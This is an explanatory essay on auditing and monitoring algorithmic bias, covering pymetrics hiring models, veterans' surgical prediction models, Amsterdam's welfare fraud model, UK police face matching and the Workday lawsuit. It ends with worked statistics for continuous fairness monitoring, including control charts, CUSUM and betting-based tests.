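A team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics's software in the summer of 2020. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, paid before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem, and they didn't say in advance which tests they would run. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* page includes the contract, the budget and the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors wrote their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics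 Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), on their own.

The auditors received the code for seven finished models and a blank template. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from recent work and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the last came with its data.

The code calculated the impact ratios correctly and did not use sex or ethnicity to score anyone. The auditors also tried to trick the software into approving a biased model by using invented employee data, but failed. The software allowed data scientists to upload untested models by hand, but company rules required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

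The auditors' report states that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to several limits. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine intersectional groups, and they did not study whether the games predict job performance. They also left out the yearly checks on deployed models.

A more important gap was that Wilson and colleagues could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Its members had applied for other jobs at other companies and had chosen to answer the questions about sex and ethnicity. The auditors thought the yearly checks were a reasonable way to catch any resulting errors, but they had not audited those checks.

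*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presents the case as an example of "accountable AI done well". The company's openness deserves that praise, but the audit's positive finding concerned the code and its results on a reference group, and the auditors never saw how real applicants fared.

### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained those results. Their data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data came voluntarily from pymetrics, which could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

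The company's researchers had earlier published aggregate figures in which no group's impact ratio fell below 0.8. The new data agree when all positions are combined, with the models recommending 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The results look different when each position is examined separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
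|---|---|---|
| Selection rate across all positions | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to white applicants' rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group's members who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
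| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The share of applications is much higher because these positions were popular, averaging nearly 490 applications each from Black applicants. Having many applications also makes a gap easier to confirm.

By the same test, six positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, four on white applicants and 17 on women. Adverse impact was more common when race and sex were combined, an analysis the 2020 audit had excluded. Of the applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, since comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate.

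Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value in place k ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

After a correction for multiple testing, 82 of the 772 positions showed statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants. The correction aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, or about four of the 82. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact. The uncorrected number is still useful because a regulator investigating one employer would look only at that employer's positions.

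### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose the supermarket uses its CV tool to hire accountants and warehouse staff.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse staff | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 330 of 600 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,150 of 2,000 (57.5%) | 414 of 800 (51.75%) | 0.90 |

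The gap for accountants is far too large to be due to chance (z is about 4.7). But the overall ratio rises to 0.90 because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where the tool treated both groups alike. The supermarket could publish that overall ratio, but a Black accountant could not use it to judge her own chances.

The researchers usually explain pooling with a more dramatic example. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Co-author Sarah Bana calls this "roughly the pattern we found" in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). The published figures fit the supermarket example better. If strong opposite biases had cancelled out, many positions should show adverse impact on white applicants, but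 only four of 877 did. Most positions seem to have had small gaps or none, which diluted the large gaps in the others.

Pooling data across jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the tool passes 80% of warehouse applicants and 30% of accounting applicants, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for accounting jobs, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the tool passes 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants overall. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.57, although the two groups pass at the same rate within each job.

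Under the 1978 federal guidelines, adverse impact was measured job by job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance for audits with data from several employers appears to combine all the data, and they recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately. But many positions have too few applicants for a clear result. An auditor could publish the overall ratio and the ratio for every position with enough data, and list the positions that were too small to test. Employers have a reason to ask for this because, in Bana's view, the hiring firm bears the legal risk rather than the vendor.

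### Limits of the pymetrics data

Race is missing for 59.83% of applicants. Some declined to state it, but employers could also forbid pymetrics to ask. Such restrictions may explain why so much is missing, because pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players answered its survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem, since they couldn't count affected applicants whose race was unknown or test positions where too few applicants' race was known. Their reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the employers who forbade the question may have had better or worse models than the rest.

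The study applies a US standard to a partly foreign group of applicants. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, and 54% gave no country, so some of the 82 positions may fall outside US law. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the job.

The researchers also didn't know whom the employers hired. They treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is plausible, but some employers sorted the scores into three or five levels and may have called only applicants in the top level, which could change the gaps.

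The data end in 2022, the year pymetrics was sold. Its present owner, Harver, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), BABL AI gave an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing. The audit came six months after the last application in the data, so the data cannot be used to confirm or refute it.

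### Why the audit and the outcomes differ

The evidence doesn't establish that an audit went out of date here, because nobody has shown that the 82 positions ever had acceptable ratios among real applicants.

The simplest explanation for the different findings is that the auditors checked whether the software tested each model on the bias group, which it did, while Bommasani and colleagues examined what happened to the people who applied. Both findings can be correct. A larger sample of models would not have helped the auditors much. If 10.62% of models had a problem, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 46% of the time. But even a faulty model in the sample would have looked fine without its applicants' results.

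The applicants may also have differed from the bias group. People who apply to be software developers are not a random sample of past players, and the difference between those who apply and those who don't may vary by ethnicity. A model could then have a ratio of 0.9 in the bias group and 0.7 among applicants from the first day, even if neither the model nor the labour market had changed.

Alternatively, the models may have changed. pymetrics built them over several years and changed its technical infrastructure during that time. The auditors made no claims about models built to a client's special requirements or about later versions of the product. The data include applications from before and after the audit.

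If the yearly checks worked as described, pymetrics may have found some of the 82 problems and replaced the models. The published results combine each position's applications over the whole period, so a gap that the company corrected after a year could still appear in them.

Researchers could have distinguished between some of these explanations. The models always give the same score for the same gameplay, and pymetrics reran 495 models for another part of the study. Running those models on the original bias groups would have shown whether they still passed with those groups, and the application dates would have shown when each gap appeared. The study reports neither analysis, and the researchers' access to the data ended on 31 December 2025.

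### Applicants rejected everywhere

Data from many employers can also reveal a pattern that no audit of a single employer would find. pymetrics stored each applicant's gameplay for 330 days and reused it for other jobs. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, that share would have been about 3%, by a rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, the share was 4%, though there were only 522 of them.

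The researchers then had the models score 939 applicants for jobs they had never applied for. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have needed to apply for 25 positions, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the pattern to employers' reliance on one vendor. They contrast it with the earlier experiment, in which 83,000 invented applications went to large US firms and rejections were close to independent. This is limited evidence for their explanation because the invented applicants were about equally attractive by design. Real applicants differ in ability, and unconnected employers might all reject a weak one. The shared scores probably contribute to the pattern, especially where two companies used the same model, but the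 study can't show how much.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

The pymetrics study doesn't track any gap between groups over time. Hospital records make such tracking possible because hospitals learn what happened to every patient. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for a model's performance changing differently across groups.

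In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the predictions for each quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The models resemble a risk calculator that surgeons use, but these versions were run on past records, so their predictions could not influence anyone's treatment.

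Each model ran in two versions, one of which stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, software monitored calibration (how well predicted risks matched actual rates) across all patients together. When calibration worsened, the software adjusted the predicted risks using recent cases. It made two such adjustments for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission.

| Gap between groups | Model left unchanged | Model with updates |
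|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No clear effect on the trend |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Accuracy improved for both, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so was larger than without updates |

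At the start, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients. An assessment in 2013 would not have shown this. Racial differences in calibration, however, were generally stable for all three models, with or without updates, even as overall performance declined. A one-time assessment would therefore have stayed roughly accurate about calibration but not about other gaps in the same system.

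In the last row of the table, the gap between the sexes narrowed for the unchanged pneumonia model because its predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about as good as before. Updating the model repaired the predictions for men, and the gap widened again. Few patients would prefer the unchanged model, despite its smaller gap. Reports that track a gap over time should therefore also include the results for each group, so that readers don't mistake a decline for one group for an improvement in the model.

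The updates favoured men because about 91% of the operations were on men, so a correction that improves calibration for all patients together will mostly fit men. Women had around 3,700 operations a quarter and a death rate below the overall 1%, which means fewer than 40 deaths a quarter. Figures based on so few deaths fluctuate a lot, so the long trends are more trustworthy than any single quarter. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for their number, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%, and they had too few patients from other ethnic groups to include them. The study does not establish a general rule for whether an update will narrow or widen a gap.

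## Cases in which problems surfaced only in use

Hospital records let researchers follow a model's errors for ten years, but the public usually learns about a faulty system from a journalist, a leaked document or a lawsuit. One such case can prove that a particular kind of failure happens, but it can't show how common the failure is, because hardly anyone writes about a system that passed an audit and kept working well. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that earlier reporting on welfare algorithms, including its own, covered the worst of them. It then chose to investigate a city that had tried hard to get things right.

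### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped it would flag fewer people and be right more often. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. It flagged everyone with a risk score above 0.56.

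The city's own analysts tested the model for bias, which makes this a first-party assessment. The city also consulted its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the firm Deloitte, and all of them approved, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an article from MIT Technology Review. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee that represents welfare recipients, asked the city to abandon the experiment.

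Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
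| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last measure makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants, and the other three make it look biased against everyone else. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 to see how it would perform on recent cases. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a task, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

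The analysts corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had needed an investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who had not needed one, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than non-parents, and the correction widened this gap, but the city did not test for this side effect.

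The test before use had thus caught one serious bias in time to fix it. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on people whose benefits depended on the result. The register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

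Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to a mismatch between the training data and the welfare population. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A cut-off that suits the training data will therefore flag far too many recipients. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

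The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The z-score would be about 1.8, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be clearly significant. The newsroom's published method does not include a significance test. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

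The city discovered the new pattern itself because it had planned to check the pilot for bias and accuracy. The reporters later found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a comparison the city says it never made. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

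Few authorities are this open. In other investigations, the same newsroom fought for more than a year to get comparable material, and the city of Rotterdam told its reporters that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's failure is well documented partly because the city was unusually careful and open, and a careless authority with a worse model might leave no figures to report.

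In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager would have liked another twelve months to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, who had shown bias against the same groups as the model in the pilot. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claim about equal treatment that the pilot contradicted.

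An outside auditor might have asked about parents or questioned the cut-off. But an auditor who applied the city's chosen measure to the same applications from 2021 and 2022 would probably have passed the corrected model too, because they would have had no evidence about the people who applied in 2023.

### Face matching in the British police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office, the interior ministry, provides the system, which uses matching software from Cognitec. Police make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

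The ministry upgraded the software in 2021 and tested it in 2022. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the tests showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches, as well as more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 the ministry commissioned an outside assessment from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which had neither built nor used the software. By then police had been using the upgraded version for about two years.

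The laboratory had tested a different company's software for two police forces and found no differences between groups in searches of this type, according to *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary. That result did not hold for Cognitec's product.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the new test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers from six groups. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. When the researchers set no minimum score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a minimum, it also returns wrong candidates when the right person isn't in the database.

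The operator can prevent this by setting a match threshold. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the database returned at least one face above the threshold. The last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| Match threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches: Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
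| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct matches, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

The same software, run on the same pictures, is thus heavily biased at a threshold of 0.70 and produces no false matches for anyone at 0.90. The size of the bias also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women, a figure that newspapers repeated. At 0.70, it is only about five times as high, but the gap is 57 percentage points instead of 10, so many more Black women would be falsely matched.

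The factor of 100 also depends on very few false matches. With 82 white women and about ten searches for each, a rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. The racial gap itself is not in doubt, since the difference between white people and the other two groups is highly significant.

A very high threshold replaces this problem with unequal rates of missed matches. At 0.90 the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Missed matches can matter too, because police also use the system to identify missing or dead people.

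A false match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture, so each group's risk also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if the people police searched for resembled the people they arrest. White men would be the largest group among these wrong candidates, at 29%, but they account for about 69% of the arrests used in the estimate. Black women would make up 9% of the wrong candidates but account for only 1% of the arrests.

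The ministry knew of the problem long before the public did. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that it received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

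At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from about 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. The higher threshold may have removed many real suspects as well as false matches. The laboratory used pictures that were in focus and showed the whole face, but pictures from security cameras are often worse, and poor pictures can lower the scores of correct matches too. Checking this would require following up a sample of the searches at both thresholds.

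The Home Office and the police chiefs refuse to say which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office's summary suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. According to the summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false match rates differ most between groups. The Home Office describes this finding as a higher risk for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

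The public learned of the bias when the ministry published the report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had heard about it only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and the laboratory did not test how well officers spot false matches.

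By the time of publication, police forces had reissued their training and guidance. The ministry had bought a different algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in police work in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Upgrading the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. The police were using version 5.5 although version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If the claim is true, the police had the opposite problem from an employer with a rented model. Their software stayed the same, so old test results remained valid, but the bias went uncorrected.

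This case is mainly evidence that an organisation can measure a bias, correct it and then undo the correction because the biased setting is more useful. It is weak evidence that assessments go out of date, since the ministry's own test had pointed to a bias in 2022.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that software from the company Workday kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies responsibility, and no court has found that its software discriminated against anyone.

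The rulings so far do not concern any bias tests that Workday or its customers ran before using the tools, so the case can't yet show that an assessment missed something. It illustrates how applicants can challenge a tool they have no access to. Mobley could see only his own rejections and had to sue before he could demand any of the company's data.

The court first had to decide whether job applicants can sue a software company that isn't the employer they applied to. It ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency" because it did not recruit candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers if they had delegated the rejecting or advancing of applicants to it. The court found only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged this, so they still have to prove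 it.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to people aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) points out that the legal bar at that stage is low. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts share this view.

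In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing), an employment lawyer who read the court's order of 6 March 2026 concludes that it changed little. Some headlines have nonetheless made the rulings sound like defeats on the substance. In June the judge let claims under California law proceed. Workday had objected that this law does not protect applicants outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere, but the judge held that it could apply to what Workday did at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

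The latest stage began on 10 November 2026. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, potentially millions of people, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, so its members would have to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings, in which the company disputes almost every step between the software and a rejection.

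Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Employers decide whether to switch the features on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over do not include it. The expert also gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

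These arguments come from one side, but the difficulties are real for anyone measuring bias in a deployed tool. Calculating a selection rate by age requires each applicant's age and a record of who received a score. Without both, neither the plaintiffs nor Workday can use an impact ratio to settle the dispute. If the tools work differently at every employer, any one employer would also learn little from a single audit of Workday's product. Workday would have difficulty citing this variation to oppose a group lawsuit while offering one general audit as reassurance to all its customers.

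Workday also makes a weaker argument from the fact that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at both kinds of employer. Suppose employers without the feature reject 95% of older applicants and those with it reject 97%. Someone who applied to ten of each would most likely see almost nothing but rejections from both, even though the feature had cut the chance of success from 5% to 3%. Individual accounts can't reveal that difference, but comparing selection rates across many applicants could.

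If the court accepts that employers alone make the decisions, rejected applicants may have to bring their claims against the employers instead. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue as a group, but not yet whether the software treated any of them unfairly.

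## How continuous monitoring works and what it catches

Amsterdam had planned to check the results of its welfare model's pilot, which is how it noticed that the model's bias had reversed. Continuous monitoring makes such checks routine. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them but leaves the method open, so the provider of the supermarket's CV tool will have to design its own method.

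### From log entry to correction

Monitoring begins with a log. For each CV, the tool should record the date, the job, the score, the cut-off and the decision, along with the versions of the software, the instructions and the language model. Facchini recommends recording the version for every response because a rented model can change while keeping its name. The entries may be stored in different places, for example if the provider keeps the scores and the supermarket keeps the decisions. Scattered logs are one of many obstacles to monitoring that Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST that draws on three expert workshops and 87 papers.

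The supermarket then links each entry to the applicant's sex and ethnicity, if known, and keeps these details where recruiters can't see them. The monitor uses the linked records to calculate each group's selection rate for every job with enough applicants. Separate figures for each group are needed because overall accuracy can improve while gaps between groups remain. This happened in the study of surgical predictions, where software that checked all patients together improved accuracy but left some gaps as wide as before.

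The monitor can also run the same few hundred invented CVs through the tool every night. These CVs never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the tool. A shift in the live selection rates could also come from a change in the applicants.

A monitor detects change by comparing current results with a baseline, such as the selection rates in the last audit. But if the tool already favoured men at the time of that audit, the monitor won't flag the same bias as a change. It therefore also needs a limit that doesn't depend on past results, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. Participants in the NIST workshops said that the field lacks agreed ways to set baselines and thresholds, and that it is often unclear what to do once a monitor detects something odd. The provider should decide in advance who receives an alert, how quickly they must respond, and whether they may switch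 the tool off.

After an alarm, an investigator has to find the cause. If women's selection rate drops in June, the investigator first checks for faulty data, such as a week in which half the records are missing. If the nightly test CVs also score lower, the tool has probably changed, and the version record may show when. If the test scores haven't dropped, the investigator looks at who applied and for which jobs.

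The provider can then restore the earlier model, if its owner still offers it, or have recruiters read every CV until the problem is solved. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a system in use has to be corrected quickly, which usually leaves no time to retrain the whole model. The supermarket can also use the log to find the people the faulty version rejected and reconsider them. After a correction, the monitor should check groups that were not part of the original problem, since Amsterdam's correction for nationality widened the gap for parents.

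Each measurement catches different problems:

| Problem | Nightly test CVs | Live selection rates | Performance of people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model update lowers women's scores | Caught within a day if the test CVs resemble those affected | Caught once enough people have applied | Probably missed |
| More women apply after career breaks, which the tool marks down | Missed | Caught | Missed |
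| Self-checkouts make experience at a till less useful | Missed | Missed | Caught months later, if at all |
| The tool has always rejected disabled applicants | Missed unless the test CVs mention disability | Missed if nobody records disability | Missed |

### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply each week, and the tool selects 30% of each group on average. The standard error of the gap is 2.9 percentage points, so a significance test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 5.7 points. In a single week, a fair tool has a 5% chance of setting off this alarm. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is much higher:

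1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

The supermarket should expect two or three false alarms a year from this one comparison. If it makes 20 such comparisons every week, for different jobs and groups, it should expect about one a week. After investigating ten false alarms, staff may be slower to look into the next alarm.

Each week, the monitor could instead test all the data collected since January. Successive tests then share most of their data, which lowers the chance of a false alarm in the first year to roughly one in three. But the chance keeps growing as long as testing continues.

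A stricter limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For example, if an update lowers women's selection rate from 30% to 24%, the tool could reject 30 more women for each week the alarm is delayed.

| Alarm when the weekly gap exceeds | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to notice the update | Extra women rejected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 points (1.96 standard errors) | 93% | 2 weeks | 60 |
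| 8.7 points (3 standard errors) | 13% | 6 weeks | 180 |
| 9.6 points (3.3 standard errors) | 5% | 10 weeks | 300 |

The best limit depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If an investigation takes an analyst one morning, two or three needless ones a year are worth it to spare hundreds of women a wrongful rejection. If every alarm shuts down hiring, the supermarket will want a limit that triggers fewer false alarms.

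### Control charts

The middle row of the table is a classic control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. It plots each new result around the baseline, with limits three standard errors above and below. The chart detects sudden large changes well, but it tests each week's result separately, so a small gap can persist for months without crossing a limit.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. The deviation in this formula is the number of standard errors by which the week's gap exceeds the baseline:

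new total = last week's total + this week's deviation − 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. If the deviations in the four weeks after an update are 2.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.0, none reaches the three-standard-error limit. But the total rises to 1.7, 2.8, 4.7 and then 6.2, so the alarm comes in the fourth week. A second total tracks gaps in the opposite direction.

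CUSUM has the biggest advantage when the change is small. If women's selection rate falls by 2.9 points, which is one standard error, the ordinary chart takes about 44 weeks on average to detect the drop. The CUSUM chart takes about 10 and gives slightly fewer false alarms. Both charts can mislead if the baseline is wrong or if normal variation is larger than expected, for example because the applicants for Christmas jobs differ from those in spring.

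### Tests that remain valid at every look

A control chart rarely gives a false alarm, but over enough years it will almost certainly give one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the auditor looks at the data.

They explain it as a game. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the tool treats the two groups differently. For each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, her money changes as follows:

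new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

A result is 1 if the tool selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. The sceptic chooses λ, the size and direction of her bet, before she sees the results. If λ is 0.15, she gains 15% of her wealth when the tool selects only the man and loses 15% when it selects only the woman. If the tool selects both or neither, her wealth doesn't change.

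If the tool selects men and women at equal rates, no betting strategy can give her an expected profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that her wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. So the monitor can check after every pair and raise an alarm at €20, and the total risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5%.

If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women from the start, a sceptic who always bets 0.15 will, at her average rate of growth, reach €20 after about 660 pairs, or a little over nine days of applicants. If the supermarket tolerates only a 1% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is €100, and she needs about 1,010 pairs. These figures assume nearly the best possible bet, which nobody knows in advance. The actual method bases its bets on earlier results, so it takes longer.

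Chugg and colleagues show that the expected number of pairs grows at most in proportion to this expression, where Δ is the gap between the selection rates and α is the permitted risk of a false alarm:

(1 ÷ Δ²) × log(1 ÷ (Δ² × α))

Halving the gap makes the expression more than four times as large. A tolerance can slow the test even more. If the provider accepts gaps of up to 5 points, a real gap of 6 points exceeds the tolerance by only 1 point, and the expression becomes about 50 times as large as without a tolerance. A provider that wants to catch gaps of 6 points quickly should therefore set its tolerance well below 5 points.

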